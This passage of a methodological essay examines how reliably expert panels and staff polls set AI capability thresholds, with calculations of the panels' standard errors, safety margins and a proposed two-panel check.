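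Some of the five may well have misread the question, but Anthropic looked for misreadings only among those whose answers implied more risk. Suppose four of 16 people think that a model has at least a 50 percent chance of meeting a threshold, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people will then appear to think the chance is at least 50 percent, three of them by mistake. A follow-up with only those six would correct the three mistakes but leave a count of three instead of four, because it would miss the person among the other ten who also misread the question.

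METR rated the selective follow-up as a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure on the five. It considered the coarse answer scale more serious, because "below 50 percent" could mean 1 percent or 49 percent. It also thought people might have rated the model lower because the survey's title named the level that the poll might rule out and a heading mentioned capabilities that the company did not expect to see. METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it skeptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It recommended more respondents, neutral wording and either an option for a chance below 1 percent or a free choice of percentage. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and months of public use.

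The poll provides a first-round split and, for the five people contacted, a change between rounds. It can't be used to estimate variance components, because one question about one model gives no way to tell a lenient respondent from one who read the question unusually. No separate group answered the question either. All 16 respondents worked for the company that made the model and probably heard the same internal opinions of it, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

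For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. If these were five different people, they made up 28 percent of the panel, close to the 31 percent who had initially dissented on Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would again have lowered the numbers, but it did not hold one this time. Publishing the unrevised answers makes the result easier to interpret but also leaves any misreadings uncorrected.

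Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model, not because of the poll. It describes the conclusion as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer. The system card supports the conclusion with examples of the model's mistakes, such as a tutorial in which a user kept finding factual errors after asking for checks. Because one person made the judgment, there is no agreement between judges to measure, and nothing in the card indicates how often another informed person would have decided differently.

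A separate survey in the same card shows how an unclear question can hide disagreement. Technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them than working without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what this figure means. One reading is that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff, instead of using AI, worked four hours for every hour they work now. An employee thinking only of how fast they write code could give the same answer but mean a much smaller overall gain.

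The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Polls taken before and after such a change measure opinion about different thresholds, so comparing them cannot show whether opinion is stable. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 fell short of functionally replacing rare experts in weapons development, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". Stating the uncertainty is more candid than giving only a verdict, but it does not tell readers what share of advisers disagreed.

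Outside reviewers may not be able to settle such questions either. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Another group of experts with the same access might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

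### How closely AI experts agree on what AI can do

The largest set of agreement data comes from a study of ordinary jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 52 researchers and practitioners who build AI agents rated 844 work tasks, such as analyzing credit data, on two five-point scales. One scale measured how completely current AI could do the task, and the other how much human involvement the task would need. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539 for the first scale and 0.511 for the second.

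Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement about the same task with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same task. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set. Suppose two experts give four tasks the ratings 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 4. The observed disagreement is 0.75, the expected disagreement is 4.82, and alpha is 0.84. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a study where different experts rate different tasks. The values of 0.54 and 0.51 mean that experts disagreed about the same task roughly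 half as much as chance would predict.

Even this moderate figure may be too high. At least two experts rated each task, and additional reviews ensured that the standard deviation of a task's ratings was no more than 1. Two ratings can then differ by at most one or two points, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the researchers used. If they calculated alpha after these reviews, the limit would have raised it. For example, if two experts chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random, and chose again whenever they were more than two points apart, their alpha would be 0.50. With a limit of one point, it would be 0.82. If the researchers calculated alpha before the additional reviews, it fairly measures how far the experts agreed.

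Shao and colleagues report agreement among the experts, but they do not report changes between rounds, variance components or a repetition with separate experts. Other researchers could use their published data to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from some experts being generally more optimistic about AI than others, which is the part that matters most for a threshold.

Other studies of AI agents often report less about rater agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers that evaluate AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a developer may release a model, and the work-task ratings would meet none of these minimums.

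These minimums apply to people or models that score many answers, so a threshold panel could not use them. If eight experts each name one cut score for one test, all the ratings concern the same item. Observed and expected disagreement are then equal, so alpha is zero whether the cut scores range from 44 to 46 or from 20 to 80. Such a panel should instead report the spread of its first-round cut scores.

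## How large the error would be for a small panel setting an AI threshold

None of the AI panels described so far both set a cut score and published the individual judgments behind it. The standard error of a threshold set by such a panel therefore has to be calculated from stated assumptions.

### Eight experts and a 100-point benchmark

Suppose eight experts each name the score on a 100-point benchmark (a standard test for AI models) at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and their average becomes the threshold. The cut scores of all the experts who might have served have a standard deviation of 10 points. Those of any two members of the same panel have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they trained together or rely on the same research. Then

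variance of the panel's average = 100 × (1 + 7 × 0.3) / 8 = 38.75

The square root is 6.2 points, so 95 percent of such panels would set a threshold within about 12 points of the average over all possible panels.

The standard error calculated from the panel's own ratings would be much smaller. Whatever the members have in common does not make their ratings differ, so the typical standard deviation among the eight is √(100 × 0.7), or 8.4 points. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 3.0 and a 95 percent range of about 6 points either way. The reported standard error would vary by chance, but about 95 percent of such panels would report one between 1.5 and 4.5, and hardly any would come near the actual error of 6.2. These figures apply to judgments that the experts record before they talk. If each expert then moved halfway to the average, the reported standard error would fall to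 1.5, while the actual one would stay at 6.2.

The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. Each cell gives the standard error the panel would typically report, followed by the actual one. When the correlation is zero, the two are equal.

| Standard deviation | Panelists | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 / 3.3 | 1.6 / 3.9 |
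| 5 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.5 / 3.1 | 1.3 / 3.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 | 1.1 / 2.9 | 0.9 / 3.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 7.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.0 / 6.2 | 2.5 / 7.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.6 | 2.2 / 5.9 | 1.8 / 7.3 |
| 15 | 5 | 6.7 | 5.6 / 9.9 | 4.7 / 11.6 |
| 15 | 8 | 5.3 | 4.4 / 9.3 | 3.8 / 11.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 8.8 | 2.7 / 11.0 |

The actual standard error ranges from 1.3 to 11.6 points. It depends mostly on how much the experts disagree and how strongly their opinions are correlated, and less on panel size. Increasing the panel from 5 to 15 experts reduces the error by 42 percent if their opinions are independent, but by only 11 percent if the correlation is 0.3. A higher correlation also raises the actual standard error while lowering the reported one, so the panels with the largest actual error in each row have the smallest reported error.

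### Which assumptions rest on data

The standard deviation has the best support. Shulruf and colleagues surveyed 17 clinical teachers, who each named one score for a whole test, as members of an AI panel would. Their cut scores had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. But that is the spread within a single group, which leaves out any shared tendency to set scores high or low. If the teachers' cut scores had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation among all the teachers who might have answered would be 13.6 points.

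The teachers had also seen many students graduate, whereas AI experts have much less experience with models at a dangerous level. In the cybersecurity pilot by Murray and colleagues, the five experts' final estimates for the hardest puzzle had a standard deviation of about 19 points. They were estimating the probability of a successful attack, not a test score, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the teachers' figure, but it gives no reason to think that AI experts agree more closely than medical teachers.

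The correlation is closer to a guess. The paired panels that set college and job-training cut scores imply a value of roughly 0.4, with a wide margin of error, but only after discussion. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analyzed expert forecasts with known outcomes and found modest dependence among experts in how close their median forecasts came to the truth. This is a good reason to reject a correlation of zero, but not a reason to choose 0.3 in particular. No data support the value of 0.5, which is meant for a panel whose members share an employer. The panel size of eight comes from the invented example in the STREAM reporting standard.

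### Reasons to expect a larger error

A school can check a cut score against real pupils whose work is close to it, but for a dangerous AI capability there may be no such cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to express companies' capability thresholds as expected harm, the product of the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a successful one. For biological weapons, none of the three can be observed, because sophisticated modern attacks have effectively never happened. Experts have to estimate all three by judgment, and no later data will correct their estimates.

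Without such data, experts can still disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). They asked for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Someone near the top of that range would probably want safeguards at a much lower test score than someone near the bottom.

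Experts also dispute how the parts of a threat fit together. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so they multiply the stages' probabilities. But an attacker may have several alternative routes through some stages. Suppose one expert believes a stage has a single route with a 10 percent chance of success, and another believes it has three independent routes with a 10 percent chance each. The second expert would put the chance of getting through the stage at 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the two disagree in this way about two stages, their estimates for the whole chain differ by a factor of about seven, even though they give each route the same chance of success. Anterola and colleagues leave this dispute open and note that the answer may depend on the attackers' skill.

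A related disagreement could make the average cut score meaningless. A written test measures knowledge, but some experts believe that hands-on laboratory skill is the main obstacle. They could reasonably conclude that even an AI with a perfect score would not be dangerous, so their cut score would be above 100. An organizer who records it as 100, or leaves it out, lowers both the threshold and the apparent disagreement.

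Vague wording adds to the spread in panelists' cut scores. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The upper threshold refers to "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic thinks many models already give such help if the words are taken at face value, but it considers that reading too literal and plans to revise the text. A panelist who followed the literal wording would set a far lower cut score than one who followed the company's intention.

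If all the panelists work for the company that built the model, as in Anthropic's staff polls, they share information and also have similar reasons to hope for a particular answer. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the actual standard error from 6.2 to 7.5 points and lowers the reported one to 2.5.

All these figures leave out errors shared by a whole field, and two studies suggest that these can be large. Parry and colleagues' respondents also predicted the result of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those who could use language models and the internet, and by 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median prediction for the group with language models was 16 percent among superforecasters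 and 40 percent among virologists, with biosecurity experts in between. The samples of forecasters were small, so the size of the differences between them is uncertain, but all three medians were too high.

In the other study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

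A threshold panel has to judge how much a model with a given test score would help an attacker. These forecasters underestimated how soon models would score highly and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. A panel with the same views would probably set its threshold too low. One trial of mid-2025 models cannot show that experts still make this mistake, but similar results from future trials would be a reason to adjust a panel's threshold.

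### Reasons to expect a smaller error

Some capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, are much easier to define, because experts can draw on breach reports and databases of software flaws and can watch models attack a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, which a model reaches if it completes the attack even once within a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Panelists would not have to choose a percentage, so the cut score would hardly vary between panels that accept the test and the budget.

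The uncertainty is then in the measurement. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing the attack on each attempt has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Running more attempts reduces that error and is easier than getting experts to agree.

A shared and detailed standard also helps. Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, compared panels of dentists at two Swedish universities who rated the same three examinations for dentists trained outside the European Union. One university used panels of 10 to 12 and the other a panel of 10. The panels held no meetings and had no training in the method. One university's pass marks were between 73 and 75 percent and the other's between 72 and 74, so they differed by at most 3 points. The two groups within a single Malaysian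 dental faculty in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* differed by 16.5 points.

The Swedish panelists knew the national learning outcomes that every dental program must meet, and they taught students working toward them. This probably explains much of their agreement. AI experts have no equivalent shared curriculum, although a detailed threat model with concrete examples could partly substitute for one.

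Panelists who know the average score of human experts have a common starting point, so their cut scores are less likely to scatter across the whole scale. On the virology troubleshooting test, experts average about 22 percent and the best models in Anterola and colleagues' comparison about 52 percent. But the human baseline has its own error. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented reports, 15 experts average 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 51.7 to 72.3, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. A developer who used that average as the threshold would replace a panel's error of 6.2 points with a sampling error almost as large. Expert performance may also be the wrong threshold. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level results on the virology test as a precondition for concern, not a trigger, partly because models have already reached that level.

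A threshold for completing a well-defined cyberattack could therefore have a standard error near the bottom of the table. For a score on a written biology test, the central figure of 6.2 points is more likely too low than too high.

### How the error changes a decision

McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical model scored 47.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 42.1 to 52.5, so the standard error of its score is 5.2/1.96, or 2.7 points. Their hypothetical panel of eight set the lower of its two thresholds at 45 percent, 2.3 points below the model's score.

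The chance that the model is truly above the line, meaning the average cut score of all the panels the developer could have convened, depends on both errors. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, and the developer has no other evidence, the chance follows from 2.3 divided by the combined standard error. With the actual error in the threshold, this is 2.3/√(2.65² + 6.22²), or 0.34, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance.

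| Standard error of the threshold | Combined standard error | Chance that the model is above the line | Scores that leave the answer unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact threshold) | 2.7 | 81 percent | 41 to 49 |
| 3.0 (as reported) | 4.0 | 72 percent | 38 to 52 |
| 6.2 (actual) | 6.8 | 63 percent | 34 to 56 |

The last column shows the scores at which the developer could not be 95 percent sure whether the model is above or below the threshold. Given the actual threshold error, even unlimited runs of the test would raise the chance only from 63 to 64 percent, because that error accounts for 85 percent of the combined variance.

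If the invented panel's upper threshold of 65 percent has the same standard error as the lower one, a score must be above 56 to be clearly above the lower threshold and below 54 to be clearly below the upper one. No score meets both conditions, so the developer could never be confident that a model belongs in the "moderately concerning" category. The thresholds would have to be at least 23 points apart for any score to be clearly between them.

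Even a crude estimate can support a firm decision if it is far from the threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model with advanced cyber skills could add about $68 billion a year in harm, although they describe their inputs as illustrative. The estimate scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even at the bottom of that range, the added harm would be about $14 billion, well above their reference point of $1 billion. Their conclusion about more restricted access is less secure because that estimate is much closer to the reference point.

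### Safety margins

A developer who treats 45 as an exact line acts as if missing a dangerous model and raising a false alarm were equally bad. If a miss is worse, the developer should apply safeguards at a lower score. Manufacturers face a similar choice when they measure parts against a specification. A guide from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) describes how to set acceptance limits that balance the risk of accepting a bad part against the risk of rejecting a good one.

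Suppose a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is above the line exceeds 1/(1 + *R*). The score at which this happens is

trigger = threshold − *z* × combined standard error

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share *R*/(1 + *R*) of the distribution below it. If a miss is nine times as costly, the developer should act at a chance of 10 percent, and *z* is 1.28. With the actual error, the margin is 1.28 × 6.8, or 8.7 points, which puts the trigger at 36.3.

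| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Chance at which to act | Trigger with the reported error | Trigger with the actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 times | 20 percent | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| 9 times | 10 percent | 39.9 | 36.3 |
| 19 times | 5 percent | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| 99 times | 1 percent | 35.8 | 29.3 |

A developer who relies on the panel's reported error will set too small a margin, and the shortfall grows with the harm a miss would do. The formula gives every miss the same weight, although a model far above the threshold would presumably do more harm than one just above it.

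The margin's effect depends on whether the panel was too strict or too lenient. Suppose the panel was right to set the line at 45. Without a margin, a harmless model with a true score of 40 has a 3 percent chance of triggering safeguards. With the margin, which lowers the trigger to 36.3, the chance is 92 percent. Now suppose the panel was one standard error too lenient and the line should have been at 38.8. A model with a true score of 42 would then be dangerous, and the developer would miss it 87 percent of the time without the margin and 2 percent of the time with it.

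When a false alarm triggers safeguards, the developer pays for extra monitoring and security, and legitimate researchers may have to prove their identity or find that the model refuses their questions. A margin also makes the safeguards start earlier. In Anterola and colleagues' figures for the virology test, the best score rose from about 30 percent for GPT-4o in August 2024 to about 52 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. At that pace, a margin of 8.7 points would make the safeguards start about eight months earlier. If the threshold were exact, the margin would only have to cover measurement error. It would then be 3.4 points, and the safeguards would start about three months earlier.

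This can be used to estimate what a second panel is worth. If two panels have independent standard errors of 6.2 points each, their average has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the margin shrinks from 8.7 to 6.6 points. The developer could then delay the safeguards by about two months without taking on more risk, and that delay would probably be worth far more than the fees of eight more experts.

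Whoever is responsible for the decision should set the safety margin. If panelists also lower their cut scores to be safe, the threshold will include the same caution twice, and nobody will know how much. The organizer should therefore ask panelists for their best estimate of the dangerous level, without asking them to weigh the consequences of each mistake.

Developers can also avoid depending on a single threshold. In a hypothetical rule from McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves to a higher risk category if it meets at least three of five conditions, which include beating human experts on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. Errors in the separate thresholds partly cancel if different panels set them, but if one strict panel sets them all, the thresholds will mostly be too low.

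### A check with two panels

A developer or regulator could test a threshold with 16 experts and a few days of work. The procedure below adapts the earlier two-panel design for testing programs and adds the IDEA protocol from Murray and colleagues' pilot.

1. The sponsor writes a short policy statement on the harm to prevent, the kind of attacker and the safeguards that the threshold would trigger. Both panels receive the same statement and the same test questions.
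2. Two organizers recruit eight experts each from separate lists. No panel has more than one person from any employer, and the model's developer employs none of them. For a biological threshold, Anterola and colleagues recommend including experts on weapons and biodefense as well as on biosecurity.
3. Each panel writes its own description of a model that only just needs the safeguards, with its own facilitator and no contact with the other panel.
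4. Every expert privately records a cut score and the reasons for it. The experts then discuss their differences but, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, need not change their estimates.
5. The experts privately record a final cut score. The organizers deposit both rounds with a third party before anyone tests the new model, so nobody can move the threshold to suit the result.
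6. The sponsor publishes each panel's description, its first and final cut scores and the difference between the panels.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people and got usable estimates from five. At that rate, two panels of eight would take 64 invitations, which might exhaust the supply of qualified people for a narrow biological threat. The two panels would then probably share colleagues, funders and reading, so their errors would not be independent.

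If the two panels' cut scores are far apart, the sponsor learns that the reported standard errors are too small, but close agreement does not rule that out. If each panel's actual standard error is 6.2 points, the difference between their cut scores has a standard error of 8.8, and the two scores would still fall within 3 points of each other 27 percent of the time. A difference too large for the reported errors to explain, meaning more than 8.2 points, would occur only about a third of the time.

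The check also cannot detect errors in the materials that both panels receive. A badly worded policy statement would mislead all 16 experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges a similar weakness in its survey, where small changes to the definitions of severity could have moved some risks across the 10 percent line used for comparison. If the test measures the wrong skill, two panels may agree on a precise score that has little to do with danger.

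A second panel would also not reveal a mistake that the whole field makes. If virologists and superforecasters had served as the two panels for the laboratory trial, their predictions of 40 and 16 percent would have shown that they disagreed, but not that both were too high. Their average of 28 percent would have been further from the true 5.2 percent than the superforecasters' prediction alone. Cooke likewise found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

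A sponsor can look for such mistakes by adding questions whose answers will soon be known. Before the results of a trial like Active Site's come out, both panels could predict how many novices will succeed with a model's help. If both predictions are far too high, the sponsor has evidence of a shared error and a reason to reconvene the panels before adopting the threshold. This evidence would be indirect, because helping a novice with routine laboratory work is much less than helping someone carry out an attack.
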